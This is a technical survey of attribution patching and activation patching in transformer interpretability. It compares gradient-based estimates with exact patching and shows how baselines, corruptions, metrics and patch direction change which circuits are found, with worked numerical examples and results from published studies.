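Take the earlier pair of prompts about the capitals of France and Poland. The clean run is the model's run on the original prompt, and the corrupted run is its run on the altered one. Researchers can copy an activation between them in either direction. Let $a$ be the component's activation in the run they edit, $a + \delta$ its activation in the other run, and $M$ the output they track, for instance the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". The true effect of the patch is

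$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

where the model recomputes everything that comes after the component. Attribution patching estimates this as

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

An attention head's activation is a list of numbers, so the dot product multiplies each number's gradient by its change and adds up the results. This calculation is gradient times input, with the activation from the other run as the baseline.

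Attribution patching takes far less compute than activation patching. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them one by one would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching takes one run on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all the components together.

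Researchers still rely on attribution patching for serious questions. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses it to rank the attention heads behind a model's deceptive statements, by estimating the effect of replacing each head's activations from a deceptive continuation with those from an honest one.

### The same patch in two directions

The function $M(a) = \min(a, 1)$ rises until $a = 1$ and is flat afterwards. Suppose a component's activation is 0 in one run and 2 in the other:

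| Patch | True effect | Gradient at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate doubles the effect in one direction and misses it in the other, because it uses the gradient only at the point where the patch starts. A patch from 0 to 0.5 stays on the sloping part, so the estimate is exact.

One improvement that takes little compute is to average the gradients from the two runs. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) does this to find where a model processes a given attribute. The average here is 0.5, which gives the right answer in both directions only because the bend lies halfway between the two activations. For a patch from 0 to 4, the true effect is still 1 but the averaged estimate is 2.

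Integrating the gradient along the whole path removes the error. If only one component changes along the path, completeness guarantees that the result equals the effect of the patch. But each component then needs its own series of gradient calculations, which eliminates most of the saving in computation.

### Poor estimates, good circuits

In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scored the connections between components, known as edges. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

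They compared EAP with ACDC, a slower search that uses activation patching to decide which edges to remove. They judged both methods by how well they recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand for three tasks. In the indirect object task, a sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as giving something away, and breaks off at the word "to". The model should continue with the other person's name. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The third task was completing the documentation of Python functions. EAP did better on two of the three tasks and on average.

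Yet when they compared the scores edge by edge on the Python task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Both results can hold because choosing a circuit only requires separating the important edges from the rest. Suppose six edges have these effects:

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
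| Estimate | 2 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The $R^2$ is again 0.27, and the three largest estimates still belong to the correct three edges. Syed and colleagues found a similar pattern on the indirect object task, where edges in the known circuit tended to have scores further from zero and only six edges outside it had scores beyond ±0.25.

The comparison with ACDC also measured agreement with circuits that people had found, rather than with activation patching. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect. A search based on exact measurements can still make poor choices about which edges to drop.

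They also reported that the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and concluded that attribution patching about doubles the apparent size of effects. The slope does not show this, because scatter alone would produce a slope near one half. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates are about as spread out as the true effects. Attribution patching did badly overestimate some individual edges. For the outliers that Syed and colleagues traced, the output flattened as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, as in the patch from 0 to 2.

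### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a small estimate from attribution patching. These misses are more damaging than false alarms, because a researcher can catch a false alarm by patching the few components with the largest estimates, but can find a miss only by patching every component. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of misses.

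One source of error is saturation, which also affects gradients for inputs. An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from that position. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the information stored at those positions. If one score $s$ changes while the others stay fixed, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ if $s$ is measured relative to the others. At $s = 8$ the weight is 0.9997 and the curve is almost flat. A patch that lowers $s$ to −2 cuts the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88, but the gradient-based estimate is a fall of 0.003.

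The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through its effect on a later layer. The true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true effect.

Their improved method, AtP\*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows, which takes less than two extra runs. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, so the head is no longer missed. Components whose effects really do cancel also get scores above zero, which is acceptable only because the researchers expect to run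 activation patching on the highest-scoring components anyway.

Kramár and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most influential components in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and AtP\* generally improved on it. Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. The study supports using attribution patching to decide what to patch first, but it compared only rankings, so it does not show how accurate the method's estimates of effect sizes are. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that the method works worse for whole layers, where a patch changes more at once.

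### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed from integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the corrupted prompt's embeddings into the clean prompt's in $m$ steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

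Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs on them, $z_v$ is the receiving component's input and $L$ is the loss. Five steps were enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, regardless of the number of edges. But the whole input changes along the path, not one edge at a time, so completeness no longer guarantees that each edge's score equals the effect of patching that edge.

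EAP-IG also works with measures on which EAP fails, such as the popular KL divergence. The KL divergence is zero when the patched and unpatched models give the same output and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum on the unpatched run, where every gradient is zero, so EAP scores every edge at zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using blended inputs, where the gradients are generally not zero.

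Hanna and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations on all edges outside it with corrupted ones and recording how much of the model's performance remained, from 0 for the fully corrupted model to 1 for the intact one. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first block of neurons, without which little else works. On the indirect object task, both methods stalled at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

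The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG finds better circuits because it estimates the patching effects more accurately. Its scores correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task. But its total error was not consistently lower, and plain EAP came closer to the true ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG ranked edges better only among roughly the top 50. Since most edges hardly matter to a task, getting those few right probably explains the better circuits. Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for testing faithfulness. Recent work such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both methods, and gives the near-zero gradient as the reason for using EAP-IG.

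### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output down through the layers. It needs no more passes than attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task in eight models. The gap was most striking for the neuron blocks of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects and RelP had 0.956. RelP also matched activation patching better elsewhere, with the largest gains for neuron blocks and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

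The coefficients come from treating parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For a neuron's activation function, the rule uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. This ratio is the right multiplier for a patch to zero, but the estimate can be wrong for other patches. In the example $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 0.5, so a patch from 2 to 0 gets an estimate of −1, which is exact. A patch from 2 to 1 gets −0.5, although the output does not change.

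RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so a component gets no credit for changing where a head attends. Kramár and colleagues found many of the misses in queries and keys, which determine those weights. The RelP experiments scored the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and neuron blocks, so they don't show how much this matters.

### When one component covers for another

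Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a failure that is partly due to activation patching itself. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two positions makes the softmax shift that position's weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are removed.

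The gradient shows the same thing. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the score behind it is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When the positions that receive substantial weight hold similar information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the head's output depends heavily on those positions. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers, where stopping either one alone would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes neither seem responsible.

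Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the attention weights before taking the gradient, so that positions with different values enter the sum and the gradient does not vanish. It treats the scale factor in layer normalization, a step that rescales activations, as a constant. And it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues illustrate the last change with a query $4X$ and a key $5X$. Their product is 180 at $X = 3$, so setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full effect of $X$ through the query and again through the key.

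Halving the gradient corrects an error, since activation patching would find 180, but flattening the attention weights deliberately moves the estimate away from the patching result. In the example with two equal positions, patching either score alone has no effect, and plain attribution patching correctly returns zero, whereas GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing both. GIM had the best results on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whole sets of edges together.

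### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask how large the error is for a particular component and whether anyone can tell in advance. Extending the estimate by one term gives

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch size. The middle term measures how much the slope changes along the direction of the patch. Computing it doesn't require the whole table, only its product with $\delta$, which a second backward pass supplies.

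The one-feature function used earlier, $M(a) = 4a - 3a^2$, shows the effect when $a$ is patched from 1 to 0. The slope at 1 is −2, so the estimate is $-2 \times -1 = 2$. The second derivative is −6, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times -6 \times (-1)^2 = -3$. The corrected estimate of −1 is exact, whereas the original estimate had the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang turn the correction into a warning sign, the reliability score:

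$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

The size of the correction relative to the estimate, here 1.5, is a rough guide to the estimate's accuracy. A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large.

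The proposed workflow is to score every component, flag the unreliable ones and correct only those. But the numerator of the score is the correction, apart from a factor of one half, so computing the score already gives the corrected estimate. Flagging saves work only if the next step takes more computation, such as running the actual patch.

They tested the estimates on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each, they took the five attention heads with the largest true effects and averaged the errors of their estimates as a share of the range of true effects. For attribution patching this figure ran from 7.41% to 68.65%:

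| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | – | – |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 54.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | 30.56% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 34.07% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 75.07% |

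These are the errors for the heads that matter most. The median error over all heads was much lower, between 4% and 8% in the models they tested.

Such errors can change conclusions, as they do for GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Head L4H11, in the fifth layer, detects repeated names and is a known part of the circuit. Activation patching ranked it 7th, with an effect of 0.765, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated its effect at 0.174. Checking only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the estimate as unreliable. The correction raised its rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect.

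On Pythia-410M the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are too big for a calculation based on the slope and curvature at the starting point. For example, when the saturated attention weight at $s = 8$ is patched to −2, the reliability score is about 5, high enough to flag the estimate as unreliable, but the corrected estimate of the fall is 0.02 when the true fall is 0.88. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and correcting each one gives an estimate of 0.95. This multi-step version reduced the error on Pythia-410M to 18%, slightly better than no correction.

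### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang found that the nonlinearity at the patched component, which is easy to calculate, hardly predicts attribution patching's error. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as that neuron varies. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, and their correlation was 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Everything between the neuron and the output affects the output's curvature, so a repair that corrects only the next step, such as recalculating the attention weights, can fix only part of the error.

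One result is hard to explain by curvature. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients separately for each head, which by completeness should converge on the patching result. On Pythia-410M's factual task, the error was still 63.91% with ten steps, close to that of the five-step correction. On the indirect object task, it was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. If the approximation were the only problem, more steps should have brought the error towards zero. Some of the error may come from a mismatch between the effect the methods estimate and the effect the experiment measured, so the whole 69% should not be attributed to the straight-line approximation.

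The fast version of the correction can also introduce errors that aren't apparent from the formula. To handle all heads in two backward passes, Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian product for all the components together and reading off each component's part, which includes its interactions with the others. Suppose $M = a_1 a_2$ and both activations go from 1 to 0. Patching $a_1$ alone has an effect of −1, which the plain estimate gets right, but the joint product adds a correction of +0.5, making the estimate −0.5. Calculating each component's curvature separately avoids this error but takes a backward pass for each one.

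### Different repairs, different targets

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations where Zhang and Wang tested it, and it tripled the error on GPT-2's indirect object task. This is expected from its design, since the test measures the effect of patching one head alone, while GIM estimates the effect of changing several things together. Zhang and Wang say that the result doesn't count against GIM for its intended use.

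The results also depend on which heads go into the average. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M that covered all the heads, the error was 2.6% for GIM, 2.9% for AtP\*, and 4.4% for attribution patching. GIM may therefore improve the many small estimates while distorting the few large ones, which are the ones people look at.

A method that estimates the effects of single components accurately can also find faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang also ran the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with their correction calculated separately for each edge. The five-step version beat both EAP and EAP-IG on the benchmark's two measures in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect object task, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 and the correction 2.15 on the measure of recovered performance (higher is better). Which repair to use depends on whether the claim is about the effect of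 one head, which requires an accurate estimate of that head's own patch, or about a set of edges being enough to produce a behaviour, which requires a test of the whole set.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, uses this pattern to correct the estimates without second derivatives. It runs activation patching on a small sample of components and adds the median of the sampled errors to every unchecked estimate. For example, if the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, it raises all the others by 0.02. It uses the rest of its patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

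Guided-AP should be compared with using the same computing time to patch more of the top components, without making any corrections. With 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP's average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than that alternative's on three tasks. In Qwen3-32B it was 14% to 18% lower, after measuring only about 1% of the neurons in a layer. The measured sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the largest components to shift all the others, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

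The correction reduces the average error, but it helps little if a researcher only wants a list of the ten most influential neurons, because both approaches found nearly all of them.

Attribution patching also tends to misjudge a given head in the same way across prompts of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues measured each head's typical error on some prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on new ones without further patching. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. The correction saves time only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, so direct patching is better for shorter studies.

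On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had patched heads on the prompts where the estimates were large, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on the rest. A researcher would have to do more patching on the new prompts to find out whether a learned correction reduces the error or increases it.

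## Is activation patching itself a neutral standard?

Most fixes to attribution patching try to match the effect measured by activation patching, which Zhang and Wang call the "gold-standard" causal test. That reputation has a sound basis, because activation patching makes a change and measures the result, which a gradient only predicts. Once the researcher has chosen the component, the two prompts and how to measure the output, there is nothing left to estimate, and anyone who repeats the run should get the same number.

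The number still depends on those decisions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six of them:

- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to change a component's output everywhere or only on its way to one later component;
- what to replace it with;
- at which word positions;
- whether the patch destroys the behaviour or restores it;
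- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had made the same six decisions.

### The replacement value is a baseline

Researchers can't leave a component out of a running model, so they remove it by overwriting its activation, which is called ablation. They usually replace the activation with zero, the component's average activation over a set of prompts, or its activation on a different prompt. These replacements correspond to the black image, the average image and the training example used as input baselines.

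Suppose a head's activation is 5 whenever the answer is a name, plus or minus 1 depending on which name, and the output simply equals the activation. On a prompt where the activation is 6, the head's measured effect depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | New activation | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Average over prompts | 5 | 1 |
| A prompt with the other name | 4 | 2 |
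| A prompt with the same name | 6 | 0 |

Only replacement with zero removes the constant part of an activation, which carries the information that the answer is a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero if a researcher wants the circuit to include the step of identifying the answer as a name, and the average if the researcher takes that step as given.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of replacement activation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They used a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections passes on information about position, which is the same for every text. The connection belongs to the circuit if its activation is replaced with zero, which destroys the information, but not if it is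 replaced with the activation from another text, which changes nothing. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and marked down three discovery methods for missing it, although those methods used activations from other texts. When Miller and colleagues also used activations from other texts to define the true circuit, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

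Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can worsen a model's performance. The replacement deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, an activation from another prompt can make the model behave as if it had been given that prompt. To minimize spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss, because the average loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant.

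Li and Janson compared replacements on the attention heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the average and 17.7% of the loss with another prompt's activation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measured. But the percentages are small partly because they chose the constant to make the loss small. Their conclusion also depends on accepting that the right question is how well the model could have done without the component. In the example with the names, the best constant would be close to 5, so it would leave the constant part in place, as the average does.

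### Which prompt to compare with

Patching in activations from a second prompt makes the experiment more precise, because the patch traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Activations from the same sentence in Italian show where the model represents the language, and activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it handles the landmark. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that only detect that the answer is a country.

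Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the results depend on how the prompt is altered. An influential earlier study had added random noise to the embeddings of each prompt's subject and concluded that neuron blocks in the early and middle layers of GPT-2 XL recall the fact. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the earlier study. When they swapped in another subject instead, the peak was hardly visible. Across several choices of how many layers to restore at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

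They ran a similar comparison on the indirect object task with 500 prompts, counting a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Noise and name swaps detected different sets of heads under every output measure. Some of the difference seems to come from noise disrupting the model. The circuit's *name mover* heads, which copy the answer to the output, normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping names kept that pattern but reversed the names' roles, while noise split the attention, with 26% going to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then fully repaired the model's preference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Swaps can also give sharper peaks than noise, as they did on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

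Which names Zhang and Nanda altered also had a large effect. When they altered the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three name movers. When they altered the first mention and the other person's name, almost every variant of the method found all three. Neither result is wrong, because changing the second mention traces how the model works out which name is the answer, while changing the other two traces where it processes the names themselves.

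### Backup components and the direction of the patch

Whole components can be redundant, like the attention scores in Edin and colleagues' example. Suppose an output is $C = \max(A, B)$, where two components have the activations $A = B = 1$ and removing a component sets its activation to 0. Removing either component alone has no effect because the other still supplies the 1, but removing both lowers the output by 1.

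Reversing the direction changes the result. Starting from a corrupted run where both activations are 0, restoring either one raises the output by 1. The table compares this with $\min(A, B)$, which needs both components:

| Patch | $\max(A, B)$ | $\min(A, B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| From (1, 1), remove $A$ alone | 0 | −1 |
| From (1, 1), remove both | −1 | −1 |
| From (0, 0), restore $A$ alone | +1 | 0 |
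| From (0, 0), restore both | +1 | +1 |

Removal tests whether a component is necessary, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising and make the same point with logical OR and AND gates, though one sentence of their OR example names the wrong direction. They also warn that restoring a late component alone can bring back the behaviour, because its clean activation already contains the results of earlier computation. The earlier components then look unimportant even if the late one depends on them.

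Real models contain backup components. When researchers remove a name mover head from GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contribute little take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. A head that contributes 1.0 to the output would then appear to contribute 0.3, and would rank below a head that contributes 0.5 and has no backup. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical result suggesting that this could be common, because training on data with a hierarchical structure tends to spread predictive power over several components, which can then compensate for the loss of one.

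Removing components together exposes a backup, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Joint patches are also easy to misinterpret. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent neuron blocks at once, the peak effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from restoring each block alone. The extra effect belongs to the window as a whole, so a peak centred on layer 16 doesn't show that layer 16 produces the effect on its own.

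### The output measure

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The same change in logits can produce very different changes in probability. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the right answer's logit rises by 2 while the wrong answer's stays the same. The right answer's probability goes from 27% to 73% if its logit started 1 below the wrong answer's, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it started 4 above. If a researcher measures probability, a head that always adds the same amount to the difference between the two logits will look important on some prompts and negligible on others.

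Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the indirect object circuit, two heads lower the score of the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda's name swap, the correct name had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. One of the two heads had an effect of −2.2 points, which missed the detection threshold of −2.7. Both heads were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

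The choice of output measure can also reverse a ranking. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name with the total effect at its middle tokens. When they used noise as the corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens measured by probability, but only 0.77 times measured by logit difference. The claim that the model recalls facts at the end of the subject's name therefore looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure.

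Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend it, but warn that a patch can raise it merely by damaging the model. In the corrupted run, the model is usually confident in the wrong answer. Damage reduces that confidence, so the logit difference rises as if the patch had restored the right answer. They advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

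### Scoring a whole circuit

Miller and colleagues tested how these choices affect the faithfulness score of the hand-made circuit for the indirect object task. The score is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit preserves. The original study reported 87% after overwriting whole components outside the circuit with average activations and counting each component as inside only at specified word positions. When Miller and colleagues overwrote the connections between components instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

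Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. The scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

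The same problem affects circuits that newer tools find automatically. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested twelve circuits that EAP-IG had found in several families of models. All twelve recovered at least 91% of the behaviour by patching, but with zeros as the replacement, the scores ranged from 24% to 100%. Someone who saw only the patching scores would think the circuits equally good, including one for Gemma-2-2B that they would reject if they saw only the zero scores.

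The choice of replacement also affects how good hand-made circuits look. Li and Janson searched for circuits that did better on the indirect object task than the hand-made one. With their optimal constants as the replacement, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-made one. With the other replacements, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less. They take this as support for optimal constants, arguing that people found the hand-made circuit through careful study and it probably contains the important parts. That is reasonable, but it uses the circuit to validate the test, so the test can't also be independent evidence for the circuit.

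### How much the circuits themselves change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the discovered circuit would change if the prompts were slightly different. They resampled each task's prompts 100 times and reran EAP-IG, for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard index between circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either) was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. With newly generated prompts or paraphrases, the average was about 0.79. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

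Patching effects vary between prompts even when they are computed exactly, without gradients. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. For attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They conclude that an edge's effect is a "volatile random variable", but that alone doesn't make the average unreliable. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of about 5% of the average. The cut-off for selecting edges probably causes more instability, since edges with nearly equal scores on either side of it can trade places when the sample changes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that there might be a stable core among the changing edges, because their measure counts every edge equally.

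Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the greater-than task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One replaced activations with averages and summed the scores, while the other used activations from the altered prompt and took medians. The circuits shared only three edges, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often (19% and 20% of the time). The results for the indirect object task are less informative because they mostly compare bad circuits. All the circuits there had 12 edges or fewer and disagreed with the full model at least 69% of the time.

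Seemingly irrelevant details can also change the circuit a method finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the ACDC search finds substantially different circuits depending on the order in which it visits the heads within a layer. Edge attribution patching finds different circuits when only the names in the prompts change. Some of this instability is fixable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method, CEAP, whose circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG and varied less between samples of 1,000 prompts. But the paper also found that prompts built on different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and resampling will not remove that difference.

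Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied all the settings together. The study fixed its analysis plan in advance, took every setting from published software and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Each resulting circuit was converted into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, such as which layers produce the behaviour and whether many components take part. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common to a few, mainly in late layers. The output metric had the largest influence, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was the same throughout.

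Some of these figures overstate the disagreement. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-edge one scores just 0.05. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the rest came disproportionately from one metric. The fairest comparison is between circuits of the same size, using statements that name only the dominant layers, and these statements still disagreed 27% of the time. At equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones, so they do contain information about the model. Mahale studied one small model and one task.

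### Finding circuits without an altered prompt

Some researchers now try to avoid the altered prompt. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use paraphrases, which pose the same task in different words. They compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and average over the paraphrases so that effects of the wording tend to cancel. They find the few directions that the averaged gradients share within each layer, and rank heads and neuron blocks by how much they contribute to those directions. Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those of attribution patching or better. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, all ten of the top-ranked heads belonged to the hand-made circuit.

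The method doesn't need an altered prompt for discovery, but the evidence that discovery works still depends on one. To score the rankings, the researchers patched activations between clean and corrupted prompts. They describe the direction once as restoring clean activations and once as inserting corrupted ones, and the example with $\max(A, B)$ shows that these can rank the same components differently. The hand-made circuit also came from patching experiments. The loss often compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one, which is still a contrast, though a simpler one than a full second prompt.

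### What a specified intervention can establish

None of this makes a patching result false. All four results for $\max(A, B)$ are correct, and together they show that the two components can replace each other, which no single patch would reveal. Méloux and colleagues accept that a component's causal effect is well defined for a fixed prompt and a fixed corruption, but how far a researcher can generalise from it varies. The claim "removing this head lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on these prompts, with activations from those prompts as the replacement" is as firm as any measurement in this field. The claim "this head matters for the task" needs more than one experiment because it is broader.

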